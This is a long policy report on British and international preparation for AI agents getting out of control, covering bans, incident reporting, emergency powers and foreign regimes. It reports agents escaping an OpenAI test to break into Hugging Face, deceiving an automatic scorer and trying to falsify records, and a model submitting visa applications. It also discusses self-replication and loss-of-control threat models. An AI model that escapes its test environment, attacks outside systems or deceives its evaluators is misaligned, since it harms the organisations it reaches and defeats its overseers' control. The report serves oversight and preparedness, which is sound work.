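That reply is a much weaker reason to delay rules on access and incident reporting. Such rules would produce the evidence that ministers say they want, and would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. Delay is also risky because AI capabilities can grow quickly in the meantime. If task length doubled every five months, it would have grown about 12-fold in the 18 months before the peer's complaint.

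### Should Parliament ban superintelligence?

ControlAI, a British campaign group, wants governments to ban AI systems powerful enough to overcome human authority. With its support, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked ministers in January 2026 about an international moratorium (Hansard, 2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill for a British ban. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support it. The government refused, saying the bill was not the right approach.

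Sobel considers superintelligence a threat to national security and belongs to a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who want binding rules for the most powerful AI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drew up the bill and that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law.

A draft of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Individuals who intentionally or recklessly develop one could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A court would have to order the destruction of the model's weights unless it needed them as evidence.

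Officials could hardly test safely whether a system meets that definition, so the draft also covers "precursor skills" that might indicate superintelligence is getting closer. These are the abilities to attack computers, manipulate people, acquire money and develop dangerous technology such as biological weapons, all without meaningful human direction. A minister would have to set precautions that developers must take to avoid improving these skills.

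The draft contains parts of a trigger for action. It makes the Secretary of State the decision-maker and lets the minister set test thresholds that would count as evidence that a skill has improved. The minister would also have to explain to Parliament which dangers the precautions address and why they are no more restrictive than necessary, and review that explanation at least every six months. If the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every five months, it would grow about 2.3-fold between six-monthly reviews and 5.3-fold between annual ones. But the minister doesn't have to set thresholds, and crossing one would help prove a case against a developer without obliging the minister to act.

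The main difficulty with the ban is that it would prohibit much more than the harm it targets. A model that is good at finding software weaknesses can help a hospital fix them or an attacker exploit them. The draft would also make it an offence to try to automate AI research, so a ban on a future technology would stop some of what leading companies do today. If only Britain adopted the ban, the work would continue elsewhere and the resulting models could still reach British computers.

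ControlAI can reply that a ban has to start early to work. A government that waited until a system could defeat its police would be unable to enforce the law. The draft also requires the burden on a developer to be proportionate to the risk, and commits Britain to seek an international prohibition.

The case for starting early is sound, but the ban's effect depends on that international agreement. Without it, the ban would burden Britain heavily for little extra safety. The draft's six-monthly reviews and its duty to explain precautions to Parliament would be useful even in a much narrower law.

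### Would resilience work better than prediction?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take rapid progress in AI seriously but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects. They want many defences against AI risks, with resilience at the centre. Alignment is only one defence, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They also want to reform institutions, since rules and professions that merely resist AI could block its benefits. In medicine, for example, they ask how regulators could speed up drug trials instead of assuming that trials must always take years.

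Resilience needs less foresight than the other approaches, so the evidence dilemma affects it least. Better backups help a hospital whatever causes the failure, so the money is not wasted if the predicted danger never appears.

Resilience works only if there is something left to recover, and backups would not reverse a permanent loss of control. Institutions may also adapt too slowly to protect themselves from agents they never chose to use, as Hugging Face discovered. If the pace of human change limits how fast the technology moves, it will slow down the defences too.

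Besides relying on resilience, Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can gain valuable time. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can improve itself, and these tests could provide an early warning. In their first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" research papers that frontier agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with answers that are easy to check and open-ended work such as research, and they think many forecasts of sudden acceleration overlook it.

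Those results are a reason to doubt the most alarming timelines, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need the ability to write good research papers. Resilience works well against disruption that people can repair but poorly against harm they can't. Better defences also take a long time to build, so the government cannot wait for a warning before paying for them.

### Should existing harms come first?

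AI is already harming people in ways unrelated to agents escaping control. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes systems that create sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and flag workers for disciplinary action without good reason. The committee found the law on AI "patchy and confused", with many regulators but no single body to coordinate them.

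These harms have known victims, so a government that acts on them does not have to guess whether they are real. It can also find out fairly soon whether a measure worked. Spending the same money and parliamentary time on a disaster that may never happen is harder to justify to someone who has lost a job because of a faulty algorithm.

But a government that always put proven harms first would never prepare for an unprecedented one, because there would always be stronger evidence for existing problems until the new one arrived. Severity matters as well as certainty, which is why Britain plans for a pandemic of an unknown disease while it treats patients with known ones.

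Supporters of this position can answer that the two kinds of work overlap. The Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that powerful developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though the developers are often better placed to prevent harm. If the law made developers responsible, they would have a stronger reason to prevent autonomous harm too. A body that coordinated regulators could receive reports about both biased hiring tools and rogue agents.

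The overlap is only partial. Better rights for people who face unfair automated decisions would not help AISI test a model before its release, and a power to halt a release would do little for a prisoner whom an existing system has profiled unfairly. Parliament could pass both, but ministers have limited attention and few specialist staff, so they may still have to choose which to put first. CAIRF's remit covers risks to society as well as national security, so it could at least show ministers what each choice would leave undone.

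### Has any government bound itself to act?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have published a threshold for autonomous harm that obliges it to act. Some foreign laws use thresholds, but mainly to decide which developers must comply. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps, the first of which was the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds.

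Burnham's proposed guardrails would not by themselves settle when a warning should lead to action. The first is that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, but he has not specified what counts as going wrong or who must step in. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and the standards could include thresholds for action.

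Governments have some reason to avoid binding themselves to act at a set threshold. A badly chosen threshold could force a minister to take an expensive step that everyone involved thought was a mistake. Developers might also train models to score just below a published limit. Officials may have private thresholds for these reasons, but the public cannot hold a minister to an unpublished threshold.

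Britain could begin with a low-risk duty. Whenever AISI told ministers that a model had crossed a published threshold, the minister for AI would have 30 days to tell Parliament what the government would do and why. The government could choose to do nothing, but the minister would have to defend that choice.

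## How does a government prepare for AI agents out of control?

A minister who decides quickly still needs a way to carry out the decision. If agents were disrupting hospitals, officials would have to know whom to call, what they could order those people to do, and how the hospitals would cope in the meantime. By early December 2026 the British government had set aside money for this work and put a bill before Parliament, but most of the preparation was unfinished.

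### Why do ordinary emergency plans fit poorly?

An incident involving AI agents might be harder to handle than a river flood. It might come without warning, spread beyond one region, and have an unclear cause. Officials might be unable to see where it is happening, and the emergency services might have little experience with similar incidents.

Suppose agents break into one organisation, and the number affected doubles every six hours. After one day, 16 organisations would be affected, and after three days more than 4,000. The growth rate is invented, and a real incident would probably slow down as the agents ran out of easy targets. But a committee that first met on the second day would still face a much bigger problem than one that met on the first. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, made a similar point about attackers who use AI, telling a conference in Glasgow that "we cannot fight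 a machine speed threat with human speed bureaucracy", according to Futurescot.

The developer of the agents, the computers they run on and the organisations they attack could each be in a different country. British officials could give orders in only some of those places.

Hospital staff who lose their network also can't tell at first whether the cause is a criminal, a hostile state, a faulty update or an AI agent. They need to find out because, if it is an agent, its operator may be able to stop the attack at its source. In July, OpenAI's security team noticed the attack on Hugging Face about six days after Hugging Face did.

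The first people to know that an AI agent is out of control may work for a private company, which may have reasons not to report it. RAND's *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* found that some American organisations may withhold information about a cyber incident because they fear lawsuits or damage to their reputation. The American response to cyber incidents still depends largely on voluntary cooperation, and responders have practised for them far less than for natural hazards.

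Preparation for AI incidents has the same weaknesses. The Future Society (2026), an AI governance non-profit, reported on the 2025 Athens Roundtable, an event on serious AI incidents. It found that people detect incidents too late and that "response capacity exists on paper only".

### What did RAND recommend?

Somani and colleagues published their RAND study for the British government in July 2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face. They considered how to detect a loss of control, pass the warning to people who can act, contain the system and limit the damage.

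| Stage | Main problem | Advice to governments | Advice to AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | No agreement on the best warning signs, and few independent checks | Agree a definition and criteria, share information and track computing power | Develop standard, more reliable tests |
| Escalation | No clear threshold for an emergency response | Consider compulsory reporting, and protect whistleblowers | Set rules for raising the alarm and practise them |
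| Containment and mitigation | Ordinary cyber defences may not be enough | Strengthen the security of model weights | Prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible |

The study also recommends that government institutes such as AISI coordinate with developers and other countries, and help build "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

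A failure at one stage can undermine the next. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. Early detection therefore deserves more funding than a list of stages might suggest. It is hardest for open models, because people can modify and run them without the original developer knowing.

The events of July support the advice on escalation. A practice exercise with both OpenAI teams might have shown that one was not passing its warnings to the other, whereas a better test of the model would not have.

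RAND found no agreed threshold for an emergency, and the five warning levels proposed by the Institute for Security and Technology would only partly fill that gap. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, while level 4 includes widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The Hugging Face attack was isolated and began in a test, which suggests a low level. But it did measurable harm, and some agents had tried out ways to falsify records, which suggests level 4. Officials would need to decide in advance how to classify such cases, or they would spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about which level applies.

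### What exists in Britain, and what is only a promise?

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NCSC advice on using AI agents securely | Published in August |
| Government capability to respond to AI agent incidents | Has funding, but no public opening date |
| Work by AISI and the NCSC on how to respond | Under way, with no published plan |
| Reporting of near misses | Ministers are considering it |
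| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Still before Parliament |
| Cyber Shield, a national system of AI-enabled cyber defence | In development |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Due on 9 December |

In September Narayan told Parliament that the government had committed £115 million from its Defence Investment Plan to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build "a UK Government agentic AI incident response capability". Narayan did not say how much each would receive, how many people the second would employ or when it would be ready.

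The following month, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed four investments in AI security: £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for AISI, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in important computer systems, and £60 million for Cyber Shield. It listed no separate sum for responding to agent incidents, although some of AISI's money could support that work.

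The Cabinet Office announced on 12 October that AISI and the NCSC were working on how to respond when AI agents get out of control, and acknowledged that this would take new expertise and capabilities. The most concrete achievement it reported was in prevention, where two pilots using frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. Fixing such weaknesses makes it harder for both criminals and AI agents to break in.

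Cyber Shield could eventually speed up the response by using AI agents to detect and contain breaches. It would also put more agents inside important systems, so its operators would need reliable ways to stop them. The NCSC was still looking for partners when it announced the project in July, according to SecurityWeek.

The National Cyber Action Plan could fill some of the gaps. The Prime Minister's Office promises a "generational upgrade" to the country's cyber defences, but nobody outside government can yet check whether the plan covers agents whose operators have lost control of them. The plan is separate from UK Parliament's similarly named *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), a ministerial statement from January that introduced measures for the public sector's own computers.

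Peers on the House of Lords National Resilience Committee doubt that the government is moving fast enough. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that they called Britain "underprepared" for "potentially catastrophic risks". Their report was mainly about hostile states, but a country that cannot recover from a Russian cyber attack would also struggle to recover from an attack by AI agents out of control.

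### What would the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill change?

Britain's existing rules on network security date from 2018. They require hospitals, energy companies and other providers of essential services to report serious disruption within 72 hours of learning about it. Some digital businesses, such as cloud providers, have similar duties.

The bill would require organisations to submit a short first report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). Both the regulator and the NCSC would receive the reports. Organisations would also have to report some significant breaches that had not yet disrupted a service, which would give the government earlier warning.

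The rules would cover data centres above a certain size and foreign companies that provide relevant services in Britain, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. They might not cover government services, since ministers have promised only to review whether to include them.

It was unclear whether AI developers would have to report anything. In an amendment listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), Baroness Kidron asked whether the bill's definition of a "relevant digital service" included large language models and chatbots. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, which would help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers would work out the details in later regulations, after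 consulting industry.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a much broader government clause from the same month. By this account, ministers could inspect AI companies, test their systems, require developers to test their models and penalise those that refused. If an energy company used a foreign model, the clause could apply to the model's developer as a critical supplier.

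Smith objects that ministers would have very wide discretion and that Parliament had little time to examine it. Smith also cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. This is a drawback because defenders need good models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

The power to inspect would still be valuable in an emergency, when officials might have only hours to learn what a model had done. The objection is stronger against the clause's breadth, but ministers could answer much of it by specifying in the later regulations which incidents would allow an inspection, and by reporting each use of the power to Parliament.

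None of this was law in early December. The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December.

### An invented incident, hour by hour

Suppose a London company is testing AI agents over a weekend. It rents computers from a cloud provider and has no hospital customers. The company and events are invented, but the law is as it stood in early December 2026.

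At 2 a.m. on Saturday, an alarm shows data leaving the test environment, and the engineer on duty stops every agent she can find. No law specifically requires her company to tell the government that its agents have got out. She could call the NCSC or AISI, but only if she knows the number and her employer allows it.

**5 a.m.** The company's records show that the agents entered the systems of a firm that analyses blood tests for several hospitals. They also entered a Singapore company's systems and left programs running on computers elsewhere. The engineer wants to warn everyone. A lawyer points out that an early admission could become evidence in court, and the managers spend the next five hours deciding what to say.

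If the agents reached patients' records, the organisations responsible for those records must usually tell the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, within 72 hours of learning of the breach. Nobody has told those organisations, so the 72 hours have not begun.

**10 a.m.** The company finally calls the blood-test firm, whose staff reasonably suspect a fraud. Business Quarter cites a survey in which 46% of British adults had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. A real warning can resemble a fake one because both may ask people to change a password. The firm loses another hour finding someone at the company it can trust.

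**2 p.m.** The blood-test systems fail and hospitals begin to cancel operations. According to the government's January statement, a real criminal attack on the blood-testing company Synnovis delayed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death. In the scenario, the hospitals have until Tuesday afternoon, 84 hours after the first alarm, to report the disruption. Under the bill, their first report would be due on Sunday afternoon, 36 hours after the alarm. Most hospitals would call for help long before either deadline, but they could not report that AI agents were responsible because they would not know it.

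**4 p.m.** The AI company has now contacted the NCSC, and officials meet. The health department handles the effects on patients, and the NCSC helps the blood-test firm. AISI asks for the model and the records of the agents' work, to find out what the agents were trying to do and where else they went. The company can refuse AISI's request.

Existing AI rules do not help much. They mostly apply at the point of use, and ministers' new powers concern illegal content from chatbots, according to Westminster Brief. These agents were still in testing, and illegal content is not the problem. The police could investigate a computer crime, but those offences generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at the company intended a break-in.

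Even the clause that Smith describes might not cover this company. It could apply to a developer as a supplier to an essential service, but this company supplies nothing to the hospitals, and its agents arrived without their permission. The later regulations would need to cover companies whose agents cause an incident as well as those whose products the victim has bought.

At 9 p.m., engineers trace the remaining programs to one data centre in Britain and another abroad. The British operator can probably switch off the machines under its contract with the customer. If it refuses, ministers have no power designed to compel it. In an extreme case, they could make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but no government has ever used that power, and the regulations would not apply to the data centre abroad.

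The company in Singapore may still not know about the incident. Telecompaper reports that the government wants to limit international information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). If that limit applied to these reports, officials would need another way to warn the company.

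The most damaging delay in this example is the eight hours before the company called anyone. A legal duty to report escaped agents to a single emergency number within an hour or two would have shortened it. The bill's 24-hour deadline is much better than the 72 hours allowed for most cyber attacks, but a day is still a long time for agents. OpenAI's agents needed only about three days to get from their new message board to the break-in at Hugging Face.

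### Why would anyone report a near miss?

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The American aviation regulator set up a reporting system in 1975. Pilots worried that the regulator would use their reports to punish them, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot take away a pilot's licence, began to receive the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares the lessons.

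People who report also get some protection. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and sends a report within ten days, the regulator will usually waive the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. Britain also has a confidential scheme, but makes reporting compulsory for more serious events.

Much of this could work for AI. Engineers often see trouble before their managers do, and several companies may use the same model or the same faulty test environment. An agent's work usually leaves a detailed log, which could be better evidence than a pilot's memory. Somani and colleagues recommend safe channels for employees of AI developers to disclose problems, which would help when a company wants to keep an incident quiet.

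Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI than for aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, but so few companies build frontier models that a detailed description of an incident could identify the company even without its name. Pilots also have a strong personal reason to report, since they could die in the next accident. An AI company's staff may not face that risk, and their report might help a competitor. Legal protection would therefore be more important for AI than for aviation, and some compulsory reporting would probably still be necessary.

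The government would also have to define a near miss. Agents take small unwanted actions so often that a duty to report all of them would make the important ones hard to find. A useful rule might cover any agent that reached a system outside its permitted environment, hid its actions from its operator or kept running after an instruction to stop, whether or not it did damage.

AISI could receive these reports in Britain. Like NASA, it has technical staff and no power to punish anyone. But it depends on developers for early access to their models and has had a serious incident of its own, so it might be reluctant to publish lessons that embarrass them or itself. A separate confidential team could share AISI's experts but decide for itself what to publish. The team should not handle emergencies, just as a pilot reports an engine fire to air traffic control first and files a confidential report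 later.

### Won't any plan be wrong?

Nobody has seen AI agents cause a national emergency, so a detailed plan for one will probably get important things wrong. Planners who studied only the summer's incidents would prepare for agents trying to fool an automatic scorer. The next agents might have another aim, attack something other than computers, or come from an open model, leaving officials no company to call. A detailed plan could be worse than none if officials kept following it after it stopped matching the facts. This happened to some extent with Britain's influenza plan when the coronavirus arrived.

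That is a good argument against a long script but a weaker one against preparation, because some preparations are useful in many emergencies. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, and treats resilience as a core part of national AI strategy.

The cheapest such preparation is an up-to-date list of people at AI developers, cloud companies and foreign governments who will answer at night. It would have saved an hour at the blood-test firm, and it would help just as much after a criminal attack. The list should include a way for each side to check the other's identity, and there should be a paper copy because agents might disable the network or send convincing false messages.

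Exercises can reveal which parts of a plan fail. AISI helped develop three for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how each one put 15 to 20 officials in the role of Cabinet members during a simulated crisis. British ministers could try the invented weekend described above, with a real AI company taking part and nobody knowing the cause at the start. The organisers should change the cause each time, so that people learn to investigate it instead of memorising the answer.

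Backups are useful only if an agent on a hospital's network can't reach them, so hospitals should keep a copy offline and practise restoring it. They also need to know how long they can treat patients without their computers, since they may have to disconnect them for days while engineers make sure no agent remains.

The power to disconnect other people's computers is more controversial. *Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed allowing regulations to give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems inside them, in an AI emergency. Computer Weekly reports that the powers are meant for "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, and that ControlAI backs the proposal. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords as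 a "vital safety net".

A data centre may also run systems for hospitals and banks, so closing all of it could do more harm than the agents. Ministers should normally order only particular AI systems to be switched off, and they would need to know beforehand which other services share the building. A British shutdown order would also not stop copies of the agents running abroad. The power would still be useful when a British operator refuses to act, and a law could limit its misuse by making each order expire within days unless a judge renews it.

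None of these preparations would help much once people had lost control of most of the equipment they need to respond. But an incident is much less likely to get that far if people detect it in its first hours, so the emergency number and a duty to call it are a sensible place for the government to start.

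## How do other governments and international bodies do this work?

Britain's AISI is skilled at testing frontier models but cannot force developers to provide them. The European Union, China and some US states have legal powers over developers. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements, and Singapore often has to assess new models without inside access. These approaches can be compared by who does the monitoring, what developers have to show, whether autonomous harm is a named risk, and what happens after a warning.

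### Washington tests by agreement

The main American testing body is a centre inside NIST, the federal standards agency. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. In September, President Trump told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The centre is now called CAISSI, and American officials now write "SI agent" for any AI agent, including ordinary ones.

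The centre tests models under voluntary agreements. It signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what the models can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

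Loss of control is not among the centre's listed priorities. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its focus as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control has no precedent and is therefore hard to demonstrate, so that wording could give it lower priority. The centre's cyber tests still produce relevant evidence, because an agent that escaped would need many of the same skills as a human attacker. Its researchers have also published work on agents that cheat in evaluations.

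An order Trump signed in June 2026 created a 30-day window in which developers could show national security agencies their most cyber-capable models early. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. A tester who found something alarming would therefore have to persuade the company to delay the launch.

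### What Washington did after the agent incidents

In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*, 2026). The task force first acted after an incident in which, according to the State Department, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force told companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026).

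The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first formal meeting, on 15 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches and other problems. The meeting began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force also asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risk. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That subject is closer to autonomous harm than anything in the testing centre's remit.

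The most useful federal product so far is the definition of an "SI control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the testing centre at NIST wrote with NSA and CISA, the country's signals intelligence and cyber defence agencies. In such an incident, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or safeguards their operator has set. It counts whether or not the agents affect an outsider. A criminal hijacking an agent with hidden instructions does not count, because somebody did instruct the agent.

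The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source of the harm, from a cyber security incident, in which a computer system is the target. The harm in a control incident might be an unauthorised payment or a machine that moves when it should not. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. British ministers have not published a definition of either term and could adopt the agencies' definitions.

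The ten practices are voluntary. Several address the kind of failure OpenAI had in July. Operators should limit communication between agents, discard infrastructure after one use, and assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. They should also open a channel for outsiders to report that an operator's agents have reached them. The ninth practice is to notify the government. The agencies deferred work on a common severity score, so two companies could still describe similar events very differently.

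At a NIST workshop in May, a presentation on frontier AI distinguished incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority, from information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. A government needs both, because officials learn from the notice that something has happened, and the exchange helps other developers avoid repeating it. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), another presentation that day, cited the administration's plan to add AI to existing incident response procedures.

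### The White House Accord and its deadlines

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu describes it as industry self-regulation, with four layers of controls including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The text leaves room for later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

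The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies then accepted. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal team monitoring model safety, an external auditor, and a published timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance.

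These dates make the promises easier to check, since each company should have an auditor on 1 January. But there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so the task force's 120 days could run out before any auditor has reported. Each company also hires its own auditor, as in financial auditing, but the law sets standards for financial audits and penalties for doing them badly.

### California and New York make reporting compulsory

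American states have gone further than the federal government. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours.

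California's law covers autonomous harm in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model evading the control of its developer or user and so contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are valuable because a company may use its most capable agents internally for months before releasing them to customers.

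The law defines an incident much more narrowly than the federal definition does. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. If no one is killed or injured, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and METR found that the agents' deception was aimed at an automatic scorer. A lawyer for OpenAI could therefore argue that the law, which binds the largest developers but uses a narrow definition, did not require a report. The attack was plainly a control incident under the broader US federal definition, but the federal practices are voluntary.

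OpenAI's security team noticed the attack on 19 July. If the event had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by 22 July under New York's 72-hour deadline and by 3 August under California's 15-day deadline. Neither deadline is short enough to help stop an attack like that one, but either could help other developers prevent similar ones.

### The European Union can demand answers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

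Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, using powers that AISI does not have. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

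The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code connects this risk to abilities and tendencies that testers can look for, including self-replication, deception and resistance to having goals changed. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the law.

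The code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm:

| What the model was involved in | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cyber security breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting a cyber breach is shorter than the one for reporting a death. This makes sense for an early-warning system, because a breach may still be spreading while officials wait for the report.

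The EU's AI Act gives outside experts a formal way to raise an alarm. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level. The panel must give its reasons, and the Commission may then use its powers to investigate. In Britain, an academic who saw the same danger could write to a minister, with no assurance of a reply. The Commission is still free to do nothing after an alert, and it could be hard to show that a risk is "concrete" when the harm has never happened.

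The law is less clear about incidents like those of the summer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face three weeks before the enforcement powers began. The AI Act also generally excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased model. The Commission has a stronger case over the few that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, because a developer that sells a model in Europe has to keep assessing its risks. If the exclusion does protect a developer whose agents escape from a test, the EU's strong powers would not cover testing before release, where the most serious known incidents have started.

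### China names the risk in guidance and emergency plans

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees the internet. Rules from 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Inspectors can require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. Much of this oversight concerns what chatbots say, and the rules do not cover models that an organisation develops without offering them to the public. Chinese regulators could therefore have the same difficulty as the Commission with an agent that escapes from a developer's own test.

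China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024 warned that future systems might obtain resources by themselves, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. Version 2.0, published a year later, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. The framework's advice to companies is not binding. In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory also published test results on self-replication and on collusion between agents.

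In February 2025, China's leadership issued a national emergency plan that mentions AI safety as something officials must prepare for. The plan also covers earthquakes and epidemics. Britain, by contrast, classes AI as a chronic risk and leaves it out of the scored part of its National Risk Register. China's mention of AI safety is a modest step, since officials would still need to know who can stop an AI agent and how.

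China's reporting deadlines are by far the shortest. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a significant cyber security incident, and most other network operators have had four. But these duties fall on the organisation whose network is affected. If a company's AI agents caused a hospital's computers to fail, the hospital would have to report the failure quickly, while the company might not have to report anything. A first report made within an hour will also often be wrong about the cause.

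### Singapore and Australia depend on others' access

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) leads the government's assessment of cyber risks from AI. In May 2026, MPs asked about early-warning indicators and triggers, and about Mythos, the Anthropic model that AISI had tested. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information said it had no access to Mythos and could not run its own tests (MDDI, 2026). It relied instead on published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with AI developers.

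The minister described three sources of early warning. The government talks to technology companies about new capabilities, CSA watches how attackers are exploiting weaknesses, and officials scan the country's systems for openings. The first could give months of notice but depends on what companies choose to share. The other two work whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent, but tend to give much less notice. The minister did not say what level of any indicator would require the government to act.

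CSA has legal powers over the owners of critical infrastructure, but not over AI developers. In May it wrote to those owners' boards, asking them to review their defences in light of AI. This focus is sensible for a small country, since Singapore can make a power company fix its network even though it cannot make an American company delay a model.

In the same reply, the minister said that nobody had yet seen fully autonomous agents run an attack from start to finish, but that this was "a matter of time". It happened about two months later. When an MP asked in August about OpenAI's models carrying out cyber-attacks, MDDI (2026) simply referred her to the May reply. The advice in that reply still applied, but its assessment of what agents had done was out of date.

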